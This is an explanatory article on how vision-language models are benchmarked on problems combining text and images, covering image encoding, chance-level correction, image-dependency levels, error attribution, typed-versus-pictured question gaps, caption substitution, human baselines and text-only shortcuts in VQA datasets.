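# Evaluating AI models on problems that combine text and images

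## What a question with an image asks of a model

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and count how many the models get right. Many benchmarks now pair each question with an image, such as a geometry diagram, a bar chart, an X-ray or a photograph of a street. These benchmarks test vision-language models, which accept words and images together and reply in words. Whether a high score shows that a model understands the two together, as people usually assume, depends on what the questions require, and that varies a good deal from one question to the next.

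### How an image becomes input

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It writes by predicting one token after another. An image must also be turned into lists of numbers before the model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the standard parts of a system that does this: a visual encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of these lists, called "visual tokens"; a language model; and a mechanism that lets the language model use the visual tokens. Most of these encoders start by cutting the image into a grid of small square patches. In the usual setup, described in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), visual tokens and text tokens form one sequence, and the model produces only text.

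Models can encode images coarsely. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, an open model from Google, does this. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. The commercial models use finer grids. Anthropic's *Vision* guide counts one visual token for every block of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 1,296 tokens for an image of 1000 by 1000. OpenAI uses blocks of 32 by 32.

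Large images are also shrunk before the model processes them. Anthropic's standard-resolution models reduce a picture of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 1456 by 819, so a label 20 pixels tall ends up less than 8 pixels tall. Its newer models keep more of the detail. OpenAI's documentation lists reading small text, telling solid lines from dashed ones, locating exact positions and counting objects among its models' weak points. These tasks are a fair part of reading a geometry diagram.

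### Items, accuracy and chance

An item is one benchmark question with its image or images, its answer options if it has any, and its correct answer. Accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known text-and-image benchmarks, contains 11,550 college-level items in 30 subjects, taken from exams, quizzes and textbooks. About 94% are multiple choice.

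Multiple choice makes grading easy, but it also lets luck into the score. A random guess on an item with k options is right with probability 1/k. The chance level of a benchmark, the score that random guessing would earn on average, is the mean of those probabilities over all N items:

chance level = (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + … + 1/k_N) / N

If every question has four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. On MMMU's test set, it scored 23.9%. Yue and colleagues also tried a strategy that required no understanding of the questions. Picking, in each subject, the option letter that was most often correct in a smaller validation set scored 25.8%. Chance also affected models' scores slightly, because when the grading program found no valid answer in a response to a multiple-choice question, it picked an option at random.

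Because a model can guess some answers correctly, its raw score overstates what it can do. GPT-4V, the OpenAI model that led the original test-set comparison, scored 55.7%. Suppose it either had the answer or guessed blindly, and let p be the share of items where it had the answer, a its overall accuracy and c the chance level. Then a = p + (1 − p)c, so p = (a − c)/(1 − c) = (0.557 − 0.239)/(1 − 0.239), or about 42%. This assumption is crude, since a model can often rule out one or two options and guess among the rest, but the estimate shows roughly how large the correction is. The correction shrinks as scores rise. The best models now reach 89% on MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, according to Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page.

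### One problem, four versions

Everything so far also applies to text benchmarks, which have items, accuracy and a chance level. Questions with images differ in what the image contributes, and this is easiest to see by keeping the problem the same while moving information between the text and the image.

In an invented example, triangle ABC has a right angle at B, AB is 6 cm, BC is 8 cm, and D is the midpoint of AC. The model must choose the length of BD from 4, 4.8, 5 and 10 cm. A drawing beside the text shows the triangle and its letters but no measurements. By Pythagoras' theorem, AC is 10 cm. The midpoint of the longest side of a right-angled triangle is equally far from all three corners, so BD is 5 cm. The model can work this out from the text without the drawing.

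In a second version, AC is a diameter of a circle with centre D, B lies on the circle, AB is 6 cm and BC is 8 cm. The drawing shows the circle and the triangle, with a small square marking the right angle at B. The text still determines the answer, because a triangle with a diameter as one side and its third corner on the circle has a right angle at that corner. A solver who has forgotten this theorem can get the right angle from the drawing.

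The third version goes back to the original wording but leaves out the length of BC, which appears in the drawing as "8 cm" beside that side. So the text alone fits any number of triangles.

In the fourth, the typed prompt is only "Answer the question in the image", and the image is a photograph of a worksheet with both the question and the triangle printed on it.

These correspond to four levels of image dependency that Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define for their benchmark MM-AQA:

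| Level | Definition | Version of the triangle problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative | The image only illustrates; the text is enough to answer | All lengths in the text |
| Partial | The image gives cues that help, but a solver can do without them | Right angle marked in the drawing, deducible from the text |
| Essential | Critical information exists only in the image | Length of BC only in the drawing |
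| Exclusive | The question rests entirely on the image, with no supporting text | Photographed worksheet |

Madhusudhan and colleagues needed the levels to build MM-AQA, which tests whether a model will decline to answer when it lacks the evidence. They made unanswerable items by altering answerable ones, but blurring the drawing in the first version of the triangle problem would leave the problem answerable. They therefore masked or blurred images only in essential and exclusive items, and rewrote the text in the other two kinds.

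The boundaries are less sharp than they look in the table. Whether the "partial" label fits depends on who is solving the problem, because the drawing in the second version is essential for someone who doesn't know the theorem about the diameter. Other benchmarks divide the scale differently. *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), which tests how well models find relevant documents, has an "essential" class, a "helpful" class and a class for decorative or duplicate images. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, has only two labels, image-required and text-sufficient, and the second version of the triangle problem would presumably be text-sufficient.

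In MM-AQA, a language model assigns each label in a single call. If the call fails, a rule assigns the label based on how many numbers and formulas the text contains and whether it uses words such as "graph" or "diagram". Adding the phrase "in the diagram below" to the first version would push the rule toward image dependence, though the drawing would contribute no more than before. MM-AQA's human annotators checked whether the damaged items had become unanswerable, not whether the labels were correct.

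The third version is also a joint item, meaning one that needs both the text and the image, because the text gives AB and the drawing gives BC. An item can be essential without being joint. If the drawing also labelled AB as 6 cm, marked D as the midpoint and showed the right angle, the text would add only the question, but the item would still be essential. A drawing made exactly to scale could have much the same effect, since a careful solver could measure AB against the labelled side. An item writer who wants a joint item has to deliberately divide the facts between the text and the image.

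### The steps behind a correct answer

To get from the third version to "5 cm", a model has to get six things right:

1. Read the text: the right angle is at B, AB is 6 cm, D is the midpoint of AC, and the question asks for BD.
2. Read the image: there is a triangle with three lettered corners and an "8 cm" beside one side.
3. Match the names in the text to parts of the image. The side with the "8 cm" is BC, one of the two sides that meet at the right angle. A model that attaches the 8 to AC instead gets BD = 4 cm, which is one of the options.
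4. Recall the relevant knowledge, here Pythagoras' theorem and the fact about the midpoint.
5. Reason from these facts to a length, without stopping at AC = 10 cm, which is another option.
6. Write the answer in the form that the grader accepts, whether a letter, a number or a number with its unit.

Published lists of these steps differ mainly over the third. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats it as a separate stage, "alignment", between perception and reasoning, and warns that early mistakes, such as a misread scale, often carry through to later steps. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to identify the mistake in a faulty solution, counts alignment as part of visual perception and has separate categories for misunderstanding the question, misusing knowledge and faulty reasoning. Keeping alignment separate seems worthwhile because a model can transcribe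 every letter and number in a diagram correctly and still assign the 8 to the wrong side.

Errors also occur at the first and last steps, though both look trivial. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers on MMMU and attributed 6% to misunderstanding the text and 1% to the grader's failure to extract the answer from a long response.

If the image were removed and BC were given in the text again, the second and third steps would disappear and the other four would stay the same. *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026) compares three models' scores on physics problems with and without images. The mean was 96% on text-only questions, against 64% to 89% on questions with images, depending on the model. Whenever a model had misread an image, an accurate description of it in words was enough to correct the answer, so in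 those cases the model could already do the physics. The gap in scores measures how much handling the image lowers scores only if the two sets of questions are otherwise equally difficult, and questions with diagrams may well be harder in other ways.

The image steps are still difficult for newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find simple, 316 of them with an image. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The biggest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). One of the 18 tested models assigned these causes, but a second model from a different company agreed with it in 84% of cases. The researchers also used an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong. The 73% applies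 to this collection and would not carry over to an exam-style benchmark like MMMU, where missing knowledge can cause more of the errors.

Kelly and colleagues also ran the same models with more and with less step-by-step "thinking" before the answer. For Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's strongest models, cutting the thinking from high to low reduced a strict reliability score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. Extra thinking appears to help much more with the fifth step on the list than with the second, as one would expect if a detail the model missed in the image stays missing however long it reasons.

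In an older experiment, Yue and colleagues tried to bypass the image steps by giving text-only language models a written substitute for each MMMU image, either text that a program extracted from it or a caption from another model. The substitutes barely helped. Vicuna-13B, an open text-only model, went from 31.0% to 31.9% with the extracted text and 32.7% with the caption. Yue and colleagues concluded that MMMU demands "deeper joint interpretation of images and text". That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The captions came from LLaVA-1.5, which itself scored only about 34% on the benchmark, and Vicuna scored so close to chance that even good captions might not have helped.

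A score may therefore not reflect the ability it seems to measure. If a model answers "4 cm" to the third version, the options suggest a mismatch between text and drawing, but a misreading or a slip in the reasoning could produce the same answer. If it answers "5 cm", it may not have needed the image, because 5 is the only option that gives BC a whole-number length, as textbook triangles tend to have. Models often score well on such benchmarks with no image. A single accuracy figure for thousands of items also doesn't show how many were like the third version of the triangle problem and how many were like the first.

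## Why a wrong answer is hard to trace to its cause

A wrong answer to the third version of the triangle problem can come from misreading the drawing, matching it wrongly to the text or reasoning badly, and averaging over thousands of items doesn't remove the ambiguity. Let r be the chance that a model reads an image correctly, m the chance that it then matches what it read to the text, and s the chance that it reasons correctly from there. If the three are independent and luck plays no part, then

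accuracy = r × m × s

A model that reads and matches perfectly but reasons correctly on only 60% of items gets the same score, 60%, as a model that reasons perfectly but misreads 40% of the images.

Researchers look for the cause either by reading the model's written working or by giving the model the same problem in several forms and comparing the scores. A version with every fact typed out involves no image, so accuracy on it is just s. If a model scores 90% on that version and 60% on the version with some facts in the drawing, then r × m = 0.60/0.90, or about 67%. This calculation assumes that the model reasons as well from a picture as from typed words, and several of the experiments below suggest that many models don't.

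### Judging the cause from the model's working

*Humanity's First Exam* attributes 73% of wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, based on a judge model's reading of the working. Kelly and colleagues gave the judge, Claude Fable 5.2, one failed response for each of 1,492 pairs of prompt and tested model, along with the prompt, the correct answer and any image. The judge chose a main cause for each response, and the researchers applied it to all of the tested model's wrong answers to that prompt, labelling 5,552 answers in total. They spot-checked the labels but did not have human annotators validate them.

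Some details of the wrong answers support the perception label. In 40% of the failed combinations, the answer was a near miss, off by one or wrong in a single element. A model that counts 11 keys on a ring of 12 has presumably understood the question. In 16%, the mistake involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over. The experiment on thinking effort is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge's labels. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking barely lowered its score on vision tasks. If faulty reasoning caused most of the vision errors, cutting it should have lowered the score much more.

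A wrong answer can have more than one cause. *StateSight* (2026) tests whether models can work out a spatial arrangement from a picture. In its error analysis, wrong perception was the largest category and a wrong approach to the reasoning the next largest, but some errors combined several types. The question itself can also be at fault. In the pilot for *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, many apparent perception failures came from questions that didn't specify clearly enough what the answer should be. A judge that saw only the failed answers could easily have blamed the models' perception. The researchers edited these questions until independent annotators agreed on what each one meant.

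### Moving facts from the text into the drawing

*MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment with several versions of the same problem. It collected 2,612 high-school problems on plane geometry, solid geometry and functions, and annotators made six versions of each. They sorted the sentences of a problem into three kinds. Descriptive information repeats what is obvious from the drawing, such as that D lies on AC. Implicit properties, such as a right angle or two parallel lines, take a closer look to notice. Essential conditions are the measurements, such as a side of 6 cm.

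The researchers tested 15 vision-language models on a random sample of 788 problems and also asked ten college students to solve problems. The table shows the share of correct final answers for GPT-4V, the strongest model at the time, and for the students. Random guessing would score 12.4%.

| Version | What the text holds | What the image holds | GPT-4V | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Everything | Plain drawing | 54.7% | 71.2% |
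| Text-lite | Properties, measurements, question | Plain drawing | 41.4% | 70.9% |
| Vision-intensive | Measurements, question | Plain drawing | 34.9% | 61.4% |
| Vision-dominant | Properties, question | Drawing with measurements | 34.4% | 68.3% |
| Vision-only | Almost nothing | Drawing with properties, measurements, question | 31.6% | 66.7% |
| Text-only | Everything | No image | 48.7% | 41.7% |

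The most convincing result comes from comparing the text-dominant and text-lite versions of the problems. To make the text-lite version, the annotators deleted only sentences that repeated information in the drawing. The students' scores barely changed, but GPT-4V's fell by 13.3 points because it had been taking those facts from the sentences and could not reliably get them from the drawing.

When the measurements were moved into the drawing (text-lite against vision-dominant), GPT-4V lost 7.0 points and the students lost 2.6. This comparison is the closest match to the triangle problem with the 8 cm in the drawing, and most of GPT-4V's loss seems to come from the model rather than from harder problems. When the implicit properties were deleted (text-lite against vision-intensive), the students lost 9.5 points and GPT-4V only 6.5. Two lines can look perpendicular in a drawing without being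 marked as perpendicular, so some of the information was probably missing from the problems. Without the students' scores, GPT-4V's 6.5-point loss would have looked like a failure of vision.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to give credit for partly correct solutions. GPT-4 extracted the key steps from each response without seeing the question, and GPT-4V then marked each step right or wrong. With N steps, the score is

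score = 0.7 × (correct steps / N) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

On the text-dominant version, 15.3% of GPT-4V's responses reached the correct answer through reasoning that was partly or wholly wrong.

The step score is also the basis for the paper's claim that some models do better without the drawing. InternLM-XComposer2, an open model, rose from 36.9 on the text-dominant version to 42.5 on the text-only one, and Qwen-VL-Max rose from 42.8 to 47.9. But the share of correct final answers fell from 22.3% to 16.5% for InternLM-XComposer2 and from 30.7% to 28.9% for Qwen-VL-Max. The step scores may have risen because a model without the drawing makes no statements about it that the grader could mark wrong. The effect isn't always a product of the grading, since *MathSight* (2025) found that a later model, Qwen3-VL, answered 50.5% of university mathematics problems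 correctly without the images and 40.9% with them.

### The same words, typed or as a picture

MathVerse's versions differ in how much information they give the solver. A cleaner test takes a text-only question and shows its text as an image. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called REST. REST combines exam questions, school science questions and arithmetic word problems from existing text benchmarks with new systems of equations that no model could have seen in training. Each question comes as typed text, as an image of that text, and as a mix with one part typed and the other an image.

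To take misreading out of the comparison, the researchers left out long questions and questions with mathematical typesetting, and had each model transcribe every image. The main results cover only the questions whose letters and digits the model had transcribed perfectly. Their consistency score is the share of these questions on which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong, in all three forms:

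consistency = (questions with the same answer in all three forms) / (all questions)

Consistency ranged from 6.6% to 90.7% across the 15 models. The table shows five models' consistency on all of REST and their accuracy on the word problems, which are hard to guess because they are open-ended.

| Model | Typed | Mixed | Image | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 90.7% |
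| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3-14B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 79.4% | 60.1% | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Phi-4 | 76.5% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 14.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite transcribed these word problems perfectly, but its score still fell 29 points when it had to solve them from the image, so misreading can't explain the drop. Even GPT-5-mini failed at least one form of 8.7% of the questions that it solved in another form.

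Low consistency is harder to interpret in weak models, because a model that can't solve a problem will often give three different wrong numbers. Phi-3.5's consistency on the new equations was 0%, but it solved only about 1% of them in any form. Van Sprang and colleagues found only a tendency for models to do better with text on these equations, though they conclude that the advantage is inherent. Six of the 15 models scored higher from the image than from typed text, one of them by 19 points.

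Kelly and colleagues wrote every question in four closely related versions. When one of the twelve best models failed on any version, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly in all six attempts. So a model that solves a typed question but misses the same question shown as a picture might equally have missed a reworded typed version. The gap between typed and pictured questions is informative only when averaged over many questions.

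*CrossMath* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is another reasoning benchmark designed for this kind of controlled comparison, with each problem presented as text, as an image and as a hybrid. The images come in four styles: the original, one without borders, one on a beige background, and one with a different font and colour. If models did worse on images only because of how the images looked, the loss should change from style to style. The published code runs each problem several times, which helps to separate differences between forms from ordinary variation between runs. Xu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models have a reasoning gap between text and images.

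The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gave models the same questions as typed text and as rendered images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.6 points on the images while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. For several strong models, the loss was small on perception questions and much larger on questions that needed reasoning or knowledge. In *VisTIRA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 79.9% on a set of mathematics problems given as text and 73.9% on the same problems given as images, while the small Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about one point on a subset. In *TokenSwap* (2026), models that reason step by step before answering lost 10.1 points on average, less than models that don't. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) found a clear exception to the general pattern. Google's Gemini models did best when they received the problems only as images, while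 the Claude and Grok models did worst that way.

Kelly and colleagues tested the newest models on groups of text-only questions and groups that include an image. They counted a group as solved only if all 16 answers were right, four for each of its four versions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.0 points lower on the groups with images, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.4 points lower. The two sets contain different questions, so the score gaps reflect differences in difficulty as well as the effect of the image.

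### When the question is part of a screenshot

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* from MMMU by removing questions that text-only models could answer and raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. For each of the remaining 1,730 questions, annotators took a screenshot or photo showing the question, options and figure together, with varied backgrounds, fonts and text sizes. The model receives this image and no typed question, as with the photographed worksheet in the triangle example.

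| Model | Typed question with figure | Screenshot or photo | Transcription accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 49.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0% | 48.0% | – |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 41.9% | 38.0% | 88.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 38.0% | 24.0% | 87.8% |

Chance level is about 12% in both forms. The transcription column measures how closely each model's copy of the text in the screenshot matched the original. The last two models copied the text about equally well, but one lost 3.9 points and the other 14.0. Instructing models to extract the question before solving it made almost no difference, raising GPT-4o only from 49.4% to 49.7%. Van Sprang and colleagues found that nearly the same instruction helped some models on REST and hurt others.

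MMMU-Pro also examined 60 of GPT-4o's errors on the screenshots and attributed 46% of them to reasoning, against 26% in the earlier analysis of MMMU. That comparison is loose, since the earlier figure describes a different model, GPT-4V, on a set that still included the easier questions. More direct evidence is that GPT-4o wrote shorter responses to screenshots than to typed questions, and devoted more of them to description than to analysis. If a model works through less of a problem when the question is a picture, its reasoning gets worse even when it reads the picture perfectly, and s in the formula above differs between typed questions and screenshots.

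To separate the two effects, *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) adds a third condition, in which the model gets typed text that was extracted from the image. The total loss then splits into two parts:

text score − image score = (text score − extracted-text score) + (extracted-text score − image score)

The first bracket covers mistakes in reading. The second covers what remains when the model has to reason directly from the picture, which the paper calls the reasoning-access gap. To explain this gap, the paper proposes that training has taught models to connect a picture of a problem with the right meaning but not with the problem-solving skills that typed text triggers.

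### Replacing the image with a caption

Extracted text is enough when the image contains only words. For diagrams and photographs, researchers use a caption, a description in words that another model writes. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, did this for eight open models on nine benchmarks. InternVL3-14B wrote a short caption for each image, and all eight models received the same captions. The measure is

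caption substitution = (accuracy with the image − accuracy with the caption) / accuracy with the image

A value near zero means the caption works about as well as the image, and a negative value means it works better. The caption did at least as well as the image in roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs.

On MMMU, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 58.0% with the images and about 55% with captions, a relative drop of 5.2%. InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.6% with the images and about 58% with the captions. Captions have evidently improved since the 2023 MMMU experiment, where they raised Vicuna's score by less than two points.

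Captions worked less well on CLEVR, which consists of computer-drawn scenes with coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. In one scene, a small yellow cube stands partly behind another cube. Given the image, the model correctly answered that the yellow object was a cube. The caption described the object as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and the model that read the caption answered "a cylinder". Its reasoning was sound, but the mistake came from the caption. Fu and colleagues also found large losses on two other benchmarks, RealWorldQA and SPARKLE-TSP, but the models' average there was below 10% even with the images, so those ratios are based on very few correct answers.

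A caption also leaves out whatever its writer didn't think worth mentioning, such as exact positions, lengths, and which line crosses which. Text extraction loses information too. *MMTutorBench* (2025), which tests models as mathematics tutors, replaced its images with text that a program extracted from them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 4.69 to 4.16. The extracted text lost the diagrams, the layout of the equations, and symbols other than letters and digits.

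A high score with captions is also ambiguous. The image may be easy to put into words, the question may hardly need it, or the captioner may read images better than the model under test. InternVL3.5-1B, a very small model, scored 27.3% on MMMU with the images and about 40% with captions from a much larger model. The small model therefore makes poor use of the images, perhaps because it reads them badly or because it reasons badly from what it reads. Fu and colleagues favour the second explanation for the InternVL3.5 family. They cite work by Sun and colleagues in which models skipped computation and gave far shorter answers when they received text as an image. GPT-4o's short answers on MMMU-Pro fit this pattern.

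### Unequal forms, unequal pixels and uncertain grades

A typed version of a diagram problem rarely contains exactly the same information as the diagram. MathVerse's text-only version was supposed to contain every fact, yet the students' score fell from 71.2% to 41.7% without the drawing. Either the descriptions left something out or people need a picture to think with, and the scores don't distinguish these explanations. The typed version can also make the problem easier by stating which side a number belongs to, as in "BC is 8 cm". A model that solves the typed triangle problem but fails the drawn one may therefore have misread the 8 or matched it to the wrong side. In the formula, the comparison gives r × m but not r and m separately.

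Models also don't receive the same picture, even when a researcher sends them the same file. Kelly and colleagues sent every image uncropped, but each company's system resizes and divides images in its own way, so a small label can stay legible in one system and blur in another. REST+, an extension of REST, tests the effect of such differences by rendering 1,085 exam questions in ten ways, with three fonts, three resolutions and a coloured variant. Resolution and colour changed the models' answers even on questions that they had transcribed correctly, while the font made no real difference. The best model still failed in at least one form on 30.2% of the questions that it solved in another. That share would rise somewhat with the number of forms tested, but a ranking of two models by their image scores may still partly reflect the sizes at which their systems process the images.

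Grading adds its own errors. Multiple choice avoids most of them, but open questions about figures often have several defensible answers. One prompt in *Humanity's First Exam* concerns the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign, and someone has to decide whether turquoise counts as blue. After the human solvers had tried the questions, Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of related questions and threw out 115 because of ambiguous images or wording, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or trouble with the automatic grader. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the responses under written rules about units and number formats. Claude Fable 5.2 rechecked the answers marked wrong and considered only 3% of them possibly correct. It didn't recheck the accepted answers, so the check doesn't show how often the grader accepted a wrong one.

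A grader that has to look at the figure can misread it too. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V, used as a grader, sometimes failed to recognise elements in graphs of functions, so they had to give it extra written notes. In REST, a program extracts the answers, and a response in the wrong format counts as wrong. If a model follows formatting instructions less well when the question is a picture, some of the drop in its score comes from formatting errors rather than from reading or reasoning.

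### Human scores and how people saw the image

The students' scores on MathVerse helped separate the model's failures from the difficulty of the questions. Kelly and colleagues used human solvers in a similar way. On 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%), whereas the models did worst on vision and best on mathematics. The vision questions are therefore unlikely to be simply harder.

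Human scores depend on how people see the image, but benchmark papers hardly ever describe this. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 report no human score, and another 28 give a score without the number of participants. One paper states a time limit and one states the screen resolution. For screenshots, MMMU-Pro's researchers estimated human scores from the original MMMU data instead of measuring them, assuming that people do equally well when the question is part of the picture.

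Kang and colleagues sampled 960 items from ten benchmark sets and cut each to two answer options, so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, too short for most eye movements, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before the image or only after it. Online participants also matched a box on the screen to the size of a credit card, so that the researchers could fix the physical size of the images.

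| Condition | Time with the image | Question before the image | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | No | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Yes | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | No | 75.8% |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models the researchers tested on the same items, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat people in guided search. Most of the 20 are small or old and none is a current flagship, so little can be inferred about the best models. But the results show that "better than humans" can depend on how the people were tested, which papers leave out. The number of options matters as much. When the researchers restored the original two to five options on 192 items, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

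Even guided search can underestimate what people can do. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants in guided search reached only 60.6%, a little above chance. They couldn't zoom in, and some details were probably too small to see on a fixed-size screen. Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard reference, with the same items, options and scoring for people and models. For benchmarks that depend on detail, they advise allowing zooming or labeling the human score as limited by the display.

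The four conditions also let researchers study errors without reading anyone's working. Some older models, called dual encoders, encode the image and the question separately and choose the answer that matches best. They process the image without knowing the question, much like a person who glimpses the image before reading the question. SigLIP, a dual encoder, disagreed with the majority of glimpse viewers on about 370 items. A model with the same accuracy but random errors would have disagreed on about 430. Models that process the image and question together tended instead to miss the same items as people who viewed the image at their own pace, and this was clearest among the more accurate models. Kang and colleagues don't conclude from this that people and models fail for the same reasons.

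## How the text alone can give the answer away

Kang and colleagues showed everyone the image, though only for 80 milliseconds. A model that never receives the image can still score far above chance, because the text of an item often narrows down the answer or settles it. For example, 5 cm is the only option in the earlier triangle problem that makes BC a whole number. A pattern like this is called a shortcut, because a model can use it to reach the right answer without the ability that the item should test.

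### The commonest answer

Researchers ran into shortcuts almost as soon as they began asking computers questions about photographs. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, date the first dataset of this kind to 2014. A far larger one followed in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), with 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Online workers wrote the questions while looking at the pictures. Their instructions described a smart robot that could recognise objects, scenes and expressions, and told them to ask something that would stump the robot but that anyone could answer from the picture. The question also had to require the image. Ten other workers then answered each question, and an answer from a model earned

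score = min(number of workers who gave that answer / 3, 1)

so agreeing with three of the ten was enough for full marks.

| Who answered | What they received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: always "yes" | Nothing | 29.7% |
| Fixed rule: commonest answer for that type of question | First words of the question | 37.5% |
| Neural network | Image | 28.1% |
| Neural network | Question | 50.4% |
| Neural network | Question and image | 57.8% |
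| People | Question | 40.8% |
| People | Question and a written caption | 57.5% |
| People | Question and image | 83.3% |

The image raised the network's score by only about 7 points, compared with more than 40 for people. On questions that begin "How many", the image didn't help the network, which scored 43.8% from the question alone and 40.3% with the photograph. People's scores on those questions rose from 30.5% to 86.3%.

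The network also beat people by almost 10 points when neither had the image. People had to guess from what they knew about the world, whereas the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same dataset and could learn which answers were common there. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues noticed that the colours and numbers people guessed without the image were distributed quite differently from the true answers.

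Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured how often some common answers were correct. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" scored 87%. These patterns came from the way people wrote the questions. For example, someone looking at a photograph asks whether there is a clock tower only when there is one. To correct for this, the researchers paired each question with a second, similar image that has a different answer, which also tests whether a model uses the text and image together.

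None of this showed that networks given images relied on the same habits, since a network could answer "tennis" because it had recognised a racket. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, tested this by making the common answers differ between training and test. They pooled the VQA questions and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer, so that "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went together if both answers were "white". They assigned each group to either the training set or the test set, so "white" might be the usual colour in training and "black" in the test. The photographs came from the same collection, and 98% of the words in the test questions also occurred in training. They called the new version VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and retrained existing models on it.

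| Model | VQA | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for that type of question | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| Network with the question only | 48.2% | 20.2% |
| Basic network with question and image | 54.4% | 23.5% |
| Neural Module Networks | 54.8% | 29.6% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.9% | 26.9% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 61.0% | 34.4% |

Every model's accuracy fell by at least 25 points. On yes/no questions, MCB fell from 81.6% to 38.0%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have been following a pattern from training that no longer held. Two models also swapped places, so the original ranking had partly measured how well each one learned the answer frequencies. On questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical, MCB kept most of its score (39.9%, down from 52.2%), so it was using the photographs to some extent.

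VQA-CP is a hostile test because it reverses the answer frequencies that models learn in training. In most settings, common answers are common for a reason, so it is sensible for a model to use those frequencies. The drop in scores on VQA-CP shows that the models depended on the frequencies, but not how they would have scored if the frequencies had merely been uninformative.

### Four ways to answer without looking

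The networks of 2015 learned patterns from the dataset's own training questions. Current models train on much of the public internet before they are tested on a benchmark, so they have more information for answering from the text alone.

A model can answer some questions from general knowledge, without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from the usual height of refrigerators. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMEVALPRO*, cite a question from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, that asks whether a sable or a New Zealand falcon has feet adapted for grabbing prey. Anyone who knows how falcons hunt can answer it without the picture. By their count, 43.1% of ScienceQA's items don't need the image, compared with 5.4% for the mathematics benchmark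 MathVista and 3.0% for MMMU.

Even when a question needs its image, the answer can be easy to guess from the text. *MMGist* (2026) gave language models the questions without the images, sampled eight answers to each, and measured text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. On MMMU, knowing the subject presumably helps a model rule out options. *DatBench* (2026) points out that a model with a better language component will score higher on such a benchmark even if it reads images no better than its predecessor.

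The wording of the question or the options can also leave only one plausible answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, includes a question about which recent physical process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra answered that it was a flash flood or debris flow, and cited exposed roots and broken logs as evidence. The question's mention of mud and rescue workers already suggested that answer.

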